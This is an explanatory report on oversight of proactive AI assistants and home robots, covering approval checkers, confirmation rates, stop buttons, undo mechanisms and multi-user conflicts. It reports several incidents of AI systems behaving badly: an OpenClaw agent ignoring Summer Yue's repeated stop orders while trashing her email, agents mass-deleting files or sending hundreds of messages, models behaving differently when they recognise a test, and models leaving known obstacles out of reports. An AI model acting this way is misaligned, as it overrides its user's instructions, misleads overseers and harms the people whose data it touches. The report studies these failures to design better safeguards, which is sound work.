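The bounty shows that Meta finds and fixes security flaws, but it doesn't measure how often Sentinel would let a wrong action through in ordinary use. AI Central also cites a Reuters report that some employees who tested Muse around its launch saw it bypass its guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos.

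### The check in dots, and figures from coding tools

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act" next to the Custom Rules, so the check applies in addition to any rules the user has set. Search Engine Journal reports from OpenAI's help pages that the usual safety checks also apply when a dot acts on notes from its unprompted research. In December, OpenAI gave the example of a dot that drafts an email and waits for approval before sending it. The announcement does not state how often the checks catch a mistake, and refers readers to a dots system card for how the company tests them.

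By default, OpenAI's coding tool Codex can read files, edit within one folder and run local commands. Anything else needs permission, and a second model can now review those requests in place of the user, a feature OpenAI calls Auto-review. In an internal snapshot published by OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the limits. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to three.

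OpenAI calls this snapshot illustrative, and it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions should have been denied. A checker that approved everything would have had almost the same approval rate. Detours like these four would also need more care outside coding. A programmer usually wants the result and doesn't mind which command produces it, but if Ana refuses the email about dinner, the assistant should not text the guests instead.

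Anthropic published error rates for a similar checker in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small collection of real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

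This design depends on the user's messages. For the email about dinner, a checker could compare the draft with Ana's rules and Carla's email, but not with a request from Ana. Its miss rate could easily be higher than in coding, where the user has described a task.

### Does the assistant ask when it should?

In many products, the model itself also decides when to ask. OpenAI has trained models to do this since its first browsing agent. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* already lists confirmation prompts before critical actions, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has test results for Operator and its successor:

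| What OpenAI tested | ChatGPT agent | Operator (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that required confirmation | 91.0% | 90.8% and 92.1% |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | Not given |
| Asked before changing who can access a document | 100.0% | Not given |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | Not given |
| Did not share sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 tasks | Not given |

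OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were grading errors. At 95% confidence, passing all eight manual tests rules out only failure rates above about 31%.

These figures all measure recall, so they don't count needless requests. An agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%. The figures also don't show whether people gave good answers. GPT-5.5 reached the 94% mentioned earlier about nine months later, so progress seems modest. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI's warning that models can pass fixed safety tests and behave differently in real work, partly because they can recognise a test.

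OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse some tasks outright, such as transfers between financial accounts. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, while the two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%. Asking the user to approve such actions is not enough of a safeguard, because the user may be the one making the mistake.

### What the request has to show

If Ana had told the assistant to move dinner to 9 and the draft said 10, she would notice immediately. But she never asked for this email, so she has nothing to compare it with. The approval request therefore has to include what she would have known if she had asked for the email, above all the reason for sending it.

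| Part of the request | What Ana reads | What she might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The full email, moving dinner from 8 pm to 9 pm | The wrong day or time |
| Recipients | Four names with their full addresses | Tom from the letting agency |
| Reason and assumption | "Carla arrives at 8:40. I assume you want to wait for her." | She would rather start on time and keep a plate warm |
| Evidence | Carla's own sentence, with its date | Carla was writing about a different Friday |
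| What the assistant could not check | "I can't see Ben's calendar." | Ben needs the kitchen at 9 |
| What she cannot undo | "You can't take the email back once they have read it." | She should ring Carla first |

The third row matters most for an action the user didn't ask for. The question "Send this email to four guests?" is about the wording, so Ana could approve it without noticing that the assistant has changed her plans. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, partly covers this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that under the new version a model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want.

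The harness should copy the action and the recipients from the request it is about to carry out, because the model's description may differ from that request. The evidence should likewise be Carla's own words, not a summary. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The harness can partly make up for this by listing failed steps itself, such as an attempt to open a calendar the assistant can't access.

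For purchases, Tom's Guide recommends that a dot show the full cost, including shipping, taxes and recurring charges, before it asks for approval. If a "free" trial will cost £12 a month from February, the request should include that charge and its start date.

One request can also contain several actions. "Sort out Friday" might cover an email, a calendar change and a cancelled taxi, and Ana may want only two of them. Codex faces the same problem with computer commands, since a single line can save someone's work and then delete everything on the disk. According to OpenAI, Codex splits such a line into separate commands, checks each against the rules, and applies the strictest result to the whole line, but it can do this only for simple chains of commands. The equivalent for Ana would be three entries, each with its own button.

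All this information makes the request longer, so Ana may read less of it. A reasonable compromise is to put anything unusual at the top. If she has written to three of the four addresses this month but has never written to the fourth about anything social, the request should show that address first and can leave the email's polite opening for last.

### How carefully people review

People often accept a machine's suggestion without checking it as they otherwise would, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task, some with a highly reliable computer aid and others with only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students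 followed it about two thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

The problem doesn't seem to be limited to students in a simulator. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions don't prevent it.

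This research also suggests that adding a separate checker could mislead users. If Ana's screen shows "passed security check", she may assume the email is correct, even though the checker looked only for attacks and forbidden traffic. The label should state what the checker looked for.

Another problem is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android phones used to show before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. In medicine, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient,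 so overriding them was often right, but frequent irrelevant alerts give doctors less reason to read later ones.

However, some warnings stop most people, at least when they are rare and usually justified. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through a quarter or less of the warnings about malware and phishing. The two browsers had different users and designs, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate a cause.

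AI agents request approval often, and the requests are usually fine, so users are especially likely to get into the habit of approving them without checking. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. OpenAI cites a similar problem as a reason for Auto-review, under the heading "Approval friction harms security".

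These figures are consistent with careless approval but don't prove it. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and someone who never reads anything approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work. They were mostly programmers who had given the agent a task and knew what they wanted, an advantage Ana doesn't have when her assistant starts the work on its own.

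Planted mistakes would be a better measure. Airports already use them, inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. An assistant's developer could occasionally show Ana a deliberately wrong request, which the harness would never carry out. This would annoy some users, and Ana would need to agree to it in advance.

### Forty requests or eight

If Ana's attention is limited, it may be better to ask for her approval less often. Suppose her assistant takes 40 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, an average of 0.8 errors a day. If it asks about all 40, she soon starts skimming and catches 40% of the errors, so an average of 0.48 a day get through.

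Now suppose the assistant asks about only eight actions, and these contain 75% of the errors, or 0.6 a day. With fewer requests, Ana reads each one properly and catches 90% of the errors in them. She misses 0.06 a day, and the 0.2 errors among the other 32 actions go through unreviewed. The total is 0.26 a day, or about 95 wrong actions a year instead of 175.

The result depends on how well the assistant chooses the eight. If $s$ is the share of all errors that the selected actions contain, $c_{\text{few}}$ the share Ana catches when she gets few requests, and $c_{\text{all}}$ the share she catches when she gets all of them, selective asking is better when

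$$s \cdot c_{\text{few}} > c_{\text{all}}, \quad \text{so } s > \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

Eight actions chosen at random would contain 20% of the errors, and 0.66 errors a day would get through, which is worse than asking about everything. For the eight to contain 44% of the errors, a selected action has to be about 3.2 times as likely to be wrong as an unselected one. That seems achievable, since sending an email to a new address is probably riskier than adding a label to a message.

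Ana's catch rates are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. In this table, the eight actions always contain 75% of the errors:

| Ana's reviewing | Share of errors the eight must contain | Errors per day, asked about all 40 | Errors per day, asked about 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40% of errors in 40 requests, 90% in 8 | 44% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Almost stops reading at 40: 10% and 90% | 11% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
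| Stays careful at 40: 70% and 90% | 78% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Gains little from fewer requests: 40% and 50% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, asking about everything is slightly better, although Ana might reasonably accept 0.02 more errors a day to avoid 32 interruptions. The case for asking less often therefore depends on strong habituation. Research on alerts and permission screens suggests that habituation is often strong, but nobody has measured these catch rates for users of proactive assistants.

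The calculation also weights all errors equally. If the eight actions include every payment, they might contain only 40% of the errors but 90% of the possible harm. Asking about only those eight would then let slightly more errors through than asking about all 40 (0.51 against 0.48), but it would prevent 81% of the harm instead of 40%. This is a good argument for choosing which actions need approval by their consequences. TechRepublic does this when it recommends mandatory human approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Software can help sort actions this way. @Scale (2026), the site of Meta's engineering conference, describes language-model classifiers that score what the company's internal agents could do, rating a read-only operation differently from a deletion.

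The model that proposes the actions should not choose the eight alone. It would select the ones it is unsure about, but the most troublesome errors are those it is confident about, such as choosing the wrong Tom. The harness can use facts it can verify, including whether money is involved, whether a recipient is new, and whether Ana started the work herself. Under that last test, Ana would review most actions she didn't ask for, at least until the assistant has a track record with that kind of task.

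How much a separate checker would help depends on which errors it catches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for several layers of protection so that others can help when one fails. Suppose a checker stops half of all errors before Ana sees any request. If the errors it catches are independent of the ones she catches, the errors that get through drop from 0.26 to 0.13 a day. If it stops only errors she would have caught anyway, such as a wrong price, 0.26 a day still get through. The checker is most useful for errors Ana is least likely to catch, such as those in the 32 actions she isn't shown.

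Someone also has to check whether those 32 actions are as safe as they seem. The assistant could ask Ana about one of them at random each day, but with 0.2 errors on average among the 32 actions, she would find an error only about once every 160 days.

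## Watching, stopping and undoing, on a screen and in a room

If Ana approves only eight of her assistant's 40 daily actions, the other 32 go ahead without her approval. To correct a mistake among them, she has to see what the assistant is doing, stop it, and restore what it changed. Any of these can fail while the others work. She might see the assistant deleting her emails but be unable to stop it, or stop it but be unable to recover the emails it has already deleted.

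### Seeing what the assistant does and plans to do

Since December, users of a dot have been able to tap its profile in the ChatGPT app to open an activity view. According to OpenAI, this shows the tasks in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, what the dot is monitoring in the background, and recent results. Such a list matters more for a proactive assistant than for a reactive one, because users can't rely on memory to keep track of work they never requested. They can delete a task from the list, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way to undo what the task has already done.

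Muse keeps what Meta calls a "complete audit trail" of everything it has done and plans to do. An audit trail is a chronological record used to reconstruct events. Ana can use entries about past actions only to repair mistakes, but a planned entry such as "4 pm: email the guests about the new time" gives her until four to object. Plans are less dependable than records, though, because an agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last one. It may also carry out an action less than a second after planning it.

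A useful entry for the grocery order would contain the trigger, the assumption that nobody had shopped, the exact request, the shop's reply and the deadline for cancelling. Ana would learn almost nothing from "Handled groceries for Friday". The harness should write these entries and store them where the agent can't edit them, since the model's own report is weak evidence of what happened.

The Indian Express reports that users can also watch a dot's cloud computer live, and that OpenAI emphasises they can step in at any time. Being able to step in is of little use when the work runs overnight and the user is asleep.

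Some OpenAI products therefore make the user watch. In 2025, OpenAI required a "watch mode" for its browsing agent o3 Operator on high-risk websites such as email. A separate monitor checked the current screenshot and paused the agent if it detected signs of prompt injection. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also lists watch mode for certain sites, and its *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* says that the agent in the Atlas browser pauses on specific sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching.

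Watch mode puts a person in front of the screen at a risky moment, but it removes much of the benefit of an assistant that works while Ana does something else. She may also be present without paying attention. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising an assistant that is usually right is a similar job, with even fewer events to report.

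### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email while its user, Summer Yue, watched and told it to stop. Yue was Director of Alignment at Meta, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, so she worked on making AI systems do what people intend. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and had used it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble.

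She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising step described earlier, which dropped her instruction.

According to Willison's description of her screenshots, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She had to end all the processes on the machine, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

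This account comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and compaction is her own diagnosis. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is weak evidence that the instruction was still in the model's context while it was deleting emails. The agent added that it had saved the instruction in its memory file as a "hard rule", which is another instructed limit despite the name.

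Yue's messages failed because they were only more text for the model to interpret. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded. But she could only do that at the Mac mini, and she was using her phone. A reliable stop has to bypass the model and be within the user's reach.

The damage may have been less than "deleting" suggests. The agent reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archived ones indefinitely, so Yue could probably recover most of them. If so, an ordinary email feature that predates AI agents by many years protected her.

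### How much happens before the stop

Suppose Ana's assistant starts deleting the wrong emails at five per second, and she needs 20 seconds to stop it. She loses 100 emails. If the harness makes the assistant wait for her confirmation after every 10 deletions, she loses at most 10.

The harness can also hold each deletion for a while before carrying it out, so that Ana can still cancel it. The number of emails lost is then

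$$L = \min\bigl(b,\; r \cdot \max(0,\, t-h)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the rate of deletion, $t$ the time from the first wrong deletion until the stop takes effect, $h$ the length of the hold, and $b$ the batch limit.

The time $t$ includes noticing the problem. If Ana notices after three minutes and then needs 20 seconds, $t$ is 200 seconds:

| Safeguard | Emails lost if the stop takes effect after 20 seconds | After 200 seconds |
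|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each deletion waits 30 seconds | 0 | 850 |
| At most one deletion every two seconds | 10 | 100 |
| Confirmation after every 10 deletions | 10 | 10 |

A better stop button would do little in the slower case. Halving Ana's 20 seconds would save 50 emails, but noticing the problem a minute earlier would save 300. Of the safeguards in the table, only the batch limit works equally well if she never notices.

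Some agents act much faster. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) summarises a TechRadar report that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 per second. Someone who needed 20 seconds to stop it would lose about 9,600 files. Preventing those losses would require a limit set before the agent started deleting.

Batch limits become tedious when the job is legitimate. Deleting 2,000 old newsletters in groups of 10 would take 200 batches, and Ana would soon confirm them without looking. The batches could instead grow from 10 to 50, 250 and 1,250 as she finds the earlier ones correct, so the job would take only five. However, a mistake might then first appear in a large batch.

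The harness also has to count emails rather than commands. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots was meant to clear everything old from the inbox, so a limit of ten commands would hardly have protected her. The count must also carry over when the agent restarts or switches tools.

Stopping the assistant partway through a task can cause problems. Suppose it is moving Friday's restaurant booking from 8 pm to 9 pm, and Ana stops it after it has cancelled the old table but before it has booked the new one, leaving her with no table. Booking the new table before cancelling the old one is safer. Databases handle this problem with transactions, which either complete a set of changes or reverse them all. A restaurant's website and Ana's calendar do not share a transaction, so a pause should take effect between complete pieces of work where possible. For deletions, though, Ana will usually want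 the assistant to stop immediately, even if that leaves the job half finished.

Stopping today's run also doesn't cancel a task scheduled for tomorrow. ChatGPT agent has a separate page where users can edit, pause or delete scheduled tasks, according to OpenAI. If Ana can't find the task responsible, she can disconnect the app, as Muse's users can at any time. That should block further actions through the app even if the assistant is still running, but it also prevents the assistant from repairing anything there and doesn't recall messages already sent.

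### What a person can restore

Rollback means returning something to an earlier saved state. Programmers do this routinely because version control records each change to their code. Other software rarely has an equivalent that works across apps, so an assistant often has to compensate for an action with a second one, such as cancelling an order. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and version control may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates someone's account through the screen.

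| What the assistant did | How Ana can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a shared list | Restore yesterday's version | Ben's changes since then disappear too |
| Moved an email to the trash | Move it back in time | She may have missed a deadline in the email |
| Ordered groceries | Cancel or return them | A fee, or fresh food that the shop won't take back |
| Sent an email | Cancel it during a sending delay | After the delay, the recipients know what it contained |
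| Gave someone access to a file | Withdraw the access | Copies the person has made |
| Moved a mug with the robot | Put it back | Ben has spent ten minutes looking for it |
| Dropped the mug | Buy another | The original is broken |

Restoring a whole earlier version of a shared environment can erase changes other people have made since. The harness can avoid this by recording what each action changed and reversing only that. If the assistant added milk to the list and Ben later added bread, undoing the assistant's change removes the milk and leaves the bread.

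Delayed sending is the closest thing to an undo for messages. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds. An assistant could hold most of its messages much longer. For example, an email on Thursday morning about Friday's dinner can go out an hour later without harm. The delay helps only if Ana looks at her phone during it. At night, it would make more sense to start the hour when she next opens the app.

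A missing delay does the most harm when the agent is also fast. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* describes how a software engineer, Chris Boyd, connected his OpenClaw agent to iMessage, after which it sent over 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts. He could delete his own copies, but his contacts had already received the messages.

A contract with the seller or payment service can make purchases easier to reverse. Meta announced that eligible purchases Muse makes through Stripe's Link service come with no-fee returns and a return guarantee. This helps if the assistant buys the wrong pair of shoes, but is unlikely to help if it buys a second carton of milk by mistake.

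Undoing an action doesn't undo what the assistant learned from it. If Ana cancels the lasagne order but the memory store still contains "Ana orders ingredients on Thursdays", the assistant may place the same order again next week. The harness should mark the memory entry as disputed when she reverses the action. It should also run simple reversals itself, using steps it saved beforehand, because an agent asked to repair its own mistake can get the repair wrong too.

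Evidence on agents' ability to recover from errors is limited. Zhu and Cai found that developers had documented this ability less convincingly than agents' growing range of actions, and that many evaluations took place in settings researchers could reset. If researchers reset an inbox between runs, for example, the agent doesn't have to restore it.

### Predicting when people want to step in

Ana could watch less closely if the assistant paused when she would want to intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict those moments. At Carnegie Mellon University, they had 20 people each do 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. The researchers set half the tasks and the participants chose the rest. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. The set tasks took an average of 8.7 steps, of which participants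 did 1.6 themselves.

Participants intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated itself or got stuck on a difficult page. They also intervened over preferences they hadn't stated. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might think of a brand only when the agent was about to choose one. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially if they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

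The researchers used an algorithm to sort the 20 participants into four groups by how they intervened. One group almost never intervened, another intervened late and finished the task themselves, a third alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth made short corrections early on and then handed back control. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, and with 20 people some of the groups must have been small.

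The prediction task was to look at the steps so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and then output either "ask the user" or "continue". The test set had 251 steps, and people had intervened at about 37 of them. The counts in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores:

| Model | F1 on intervention steps | Interventions it predicted, of 37 | Needless questions in the other 214 steps | Steps judged correctly |
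|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 8 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.231 | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.286 | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 0.264 | about 34 | about 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on real interventions | 0.302 | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 0.257 | 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |

GPT-4o scored lower than a rule that asks at every step. Training Gemma on 1,247 steps from the same group of people gave it the highest F1, but the improvement is much smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Guo and colleagues report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4–63.4%, which matches the percentage-point rise in correctly judged steps for the two models they trained. Gemma went from judging 23.9% of steps correctly to 85.3%, but a program that never asks would also get 85.3%. Before training, Gemma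 asked at almost every step, so most of its gain came from asking less.

The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative. Trained Gemma predicted as many interventions as GPT-4o but asked 8 needless questions instead of 36, which would make it much less annoying to use. It still missed about 29 of the 37 moments when a person stepped in. The untrained models were fairly old by late 2026, and in this test they answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

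The researchers then put their models into a working browser agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people used it, and their ratings on six questions were on average 36.8% better than those for the earlier agent. But 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison is mostly between different people. Users may also have liked the new version because it asked less often. A comparison with an agent that asked equally rarely, but at random moments, would have shown how much the predictions contributed.

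The labels are also limited because they record only when someone watching stepped in, so a mistake that person overlooked counts as a moment when no help was needed. A proactive assistant would have even less to learn from, since its user often isn't watching. Predictions like these could add useful pauses, but a model that misses most interventions can't replace a stop that Ana can use at any time.

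### How far a robot has to stay from a person

A robot can hurt someone in less time than it takes to read a notification. Engineers of industrial robots therefore calculate how far a robot must be from a person to stop before the person reaches it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. ISO moved the specification's content into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications.

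The robot must begin a protective stop when the person is closer than the protective separation distance:

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. $C$ is a margin for a hand or arm that gets close before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

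Suppose Ben walks towards Ana's robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that the specification assumes when the system doesn't measure it. The robot moves towards him at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.3:

- Ben covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it brakes.
- It covers another 0.075 m while braking, because its average speed is then 0.25 m/s.

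Together they need about 0.77 m before margins. If the robot stops only when a person presses a button, and pressing it takes one second, $T_r$ is 1 s instead of 0.1 s. Ben then covers 2.08 m and the robot 0.575 m, so they need about 2.66 m. Every further second of delay adds 2.1 m.

In both cases Ben does most of the moving. Even if the robot barely moved, he could reach it within a second or two. Slowing down helps mainly because a slower robot stops sooner. At half the speed, with the same braking force, it would stop in 0.15 seconds and the distance would fall from 0.77 to about 0.44 m.

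A robot that has to brake gently over a full second to avoid spilling soup needs about 2.06 m, even with the fast automatic reaction. The margins can also be large. ISO 13855, a related machinery standard, allows 0.85 m for a person's reach in some layouts, which would more than double the original 0.77 m.

### Automatic stops and remote operators at home

These distances are hard to keep in a flat. Many kitchens have little more than a metre between the counters, so a robot that needed 1.6 m would stand still whenever Ben came in to make tea. If he had to stop it with a button that took a second to press, the robot would need more room than many kitchens have. A stop meant to prevent collisions must therefore be automatic, and it should run on the robot itself so that a lost internet connection can't delay it.

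A household robot also needs to be safe when people are close. A second method in ISO/TS 15066 limits the robot's speed and force so that contact won't injure anyone, with different limits for different parts of the body. This suits light, padded robots better than heavy ones. The limits draw on tests with healthy adults, so they are a poor guide for a toddler who falls against the robot. They also don't cover what the robot is holding. A gentle bump from a dish at 180 °C still burns, which is a good reason for Ana's rule that the robot never carries anything hot or sharp.

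Stopping can itself be dangerous. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, and an arm may drop its load. IEC 60204-1, the usual standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, braking and then cutting the power, and braking while keeping the power on. A robot holding a full pan beside Ben should generally stop with its power on and hold still, but if its hand has trapped his fingers, it should let go.

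A household robot in 2026 may also have a remote operator who watches through its cameras and controls it. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025 and planned the first deliveries for 2026. For chores Neo hadn't learned, 1X offered to have an employee control it with the owner's consent. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried Neo in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during the chores she watched. Neo took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

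A remote operator can recognise problems that a distance sensor can't, such as the robot throwing away papers that Ben still needs, but may react too slowly to prevent a collision. If the video and the return command add 0.3 seconds to the operator's one-second reaction time, the distance needed to stop in time grows to about 3.3 m. An operator who supervises several robots and takes five seconds to notice Ben would need about 11 m, more than most flats have. The robot therefore needs the same automatic stop when a person controls it as when a model does.

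The connection can also fail while the robot is moving. Commonly, the operator's computer sends a short signal several times a second, and the robot stops by itself if the signal is lost. If the robot waits 0.3 seconds before reacting, it needs about 1.2 m of clear space, before any safety margin is added.

Someone in the room still needs a manual stop for everything the sensors don't treat as danger. A button on the robot would work for Ben as well as Ana, but he may have to approach a moving machine to press it. A spoken "stop" works from a distance, but the robot has to hear it over a running tap. Yue's phone messages went through the language model that chose the task, and neither of these stops should have to.

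Undoing an action is also harder in a room than on a screen. Zhu and Cai note that physical consequences cannot always be reset, and an attempt to put something back can fail. The KAIST robot arm often failed to move objects, so a robot might drop a mug while trying to return it. It may be better to leave a fragile object where it is and tell Ana.

### Measuring whether oversight works

A company can list an activity view, a stop button and a restore function as features without knowing whether people use them successfully. At least four things are worth measuring: how many of the assistant's mistakes people detect, how long people take to stop them, how much work the oversight involves, and how much people can restore afterwards.

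Workload is easy to underestimate. In the study by Guo and colleagues, a set task took 117 seconds on average. People carried out steps themselves for 24 of those seconds, and the agent acted for the other 93, but anyone supervising it still had to watch. A full count of the workload would include that watching time and the time spent reading notifications that turned out to be unimportant.

Drills with planted mistakes, like the fake approval requests suggested earlier, could measure the other three. The harness could occasionally make the assistant start moving copies of old emails to a test folder, then record whether she noticed, when the stop took effect and how many emails she restored. A robot might instead start carrying an empty plastic cup to the wrong room. The drills have to happen at ordinary times, because someone who expects a fault will find it more quickly.

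The results can be combined into an expected loss per fault:

$$E = \bigl[d\,r\,t + (1-d)\,N\bigr](1-\rho)$$

where $d$ is the share of faults that Ana detects, $r$ the rate of damage, $t$ the average time until the stop takes effect, $N$ the damage from an undetected fault, and $\rho$ the share she can restore.

Suppose a fault deletes five emails per second and will delete 1,000 if nobody notices. Ana detects 60% of such faults and stops them after an average of 60 seconds, when 300 emails are gone. If none can be restored, the expected loss is 580 emails. Stopping the faults she detects 10 seconds sooner reduces the expected loss to 550, while detecting 90% of faults instead reduces it to 370. If her detection rate and stopping time stay the same but she can restore 95% of the deleted emails, the expected loss is 29.

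Keeping deleted emails recoverable for a month would therefore protect her inbox better than faster reactions would. If the same fault sent 1,000 emails instead of deleting them, $\rho$ would be close to zero, and the harness would have to hold the emails or limit their number before they were sent.

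## People other than the user

Ben never agreed to the kitchen camera, the assistant or the robot, and Ana can't agree on his behalf. Her consent covers her own data, money and time, but not filming Ben, spending his half of the grocery money or writing to his sister.

One could object that people affect each other all day without asking permission. Ana may cook fish, invite six guests and mention Ben's allergy to a friend, and nobody expects her to ask Ben first. If the assistant does only what Ana might do herself, it's not obvious why it should need more permission than she does.

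But when Ana mentions the allergy, she at least has a chance to consider whether Ben would mind. When the assistant starts work without a request, it's possible that no person has thought about Ben at all. Ana also forgets things, while an assistant can keep a year's record of what Ben eats, when he comes home and whom he brings. That doesn't mean Ben has to consent to every carton of milk. He does need to know what the assistant does with information about him, and he needs some way to object. The practical options depend on how the assistant affects him:

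| Position | What the assistant needs to know | Who may instruct or stop it | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second user with equal standing: Ben, who wants the heating lower | Who is speaking, and what the two have agreed | Both may instruct it, and either may stop it | Separate profiles, roles |
| Person it records: a dinner guest | That someone is present who never set it up | The guest may stop the recording but not give it tasks | Recording light, lens shutter, guest mode |
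| Person it addresses: the recipient of an email | How they know Ana, and whether they have objected before | Ana instructs it, and the recipient may stop messages to themselves | A label that an AI is writing, an opt-out |
| Member of a shared virtual space: a chat, document or code project | The group's rules and who enforces them | Members according to their roles; moderators may stop it there | Bot accounts, permissions, bans |

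### Two people and one thermostat

Suppose the assistant adjusts the heating every evening. Ana wants 21 °C and Ben wants 18 °C. If the assistant follows the latest instruction, they'll take turns overriding each other. If it takes the average, Ana can get her way by exaggerating. She can ask for 24 °C, and the average with Ben's 18 °C is the 21 °C she wanted. If the person who opened the account decides, and that was Ana, Ben has no say in how warm his own home is.

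*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an assistant needs an explicit rule for such conflicts, and that training for a single user doesn't provide one. The paper warns that without a rule, models may favour assertive wording or whichever role appears most often. The assistant might then follow Ana's "the heating stays at 21" over Ben's "could it be a bit cooler?", although each wants their preferred temperature just as much.

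The harness can provide part of the solution. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user an authority level, a private context and access to shared information. Authority levels suit a company in which a manager can overrule an employee, but they can't settle a dispute between two people on the same level. Ana and Ben would have to agree on a rule themselves. They could decide, for example, that whoever is home alone gets their preferred temperature, and that when both are home the assistant keeps it between 18 and 21 °C and asks both before changing it. Even this rule favours whoever prefers the current temperature, because the heating stays where it is if they can't agree.

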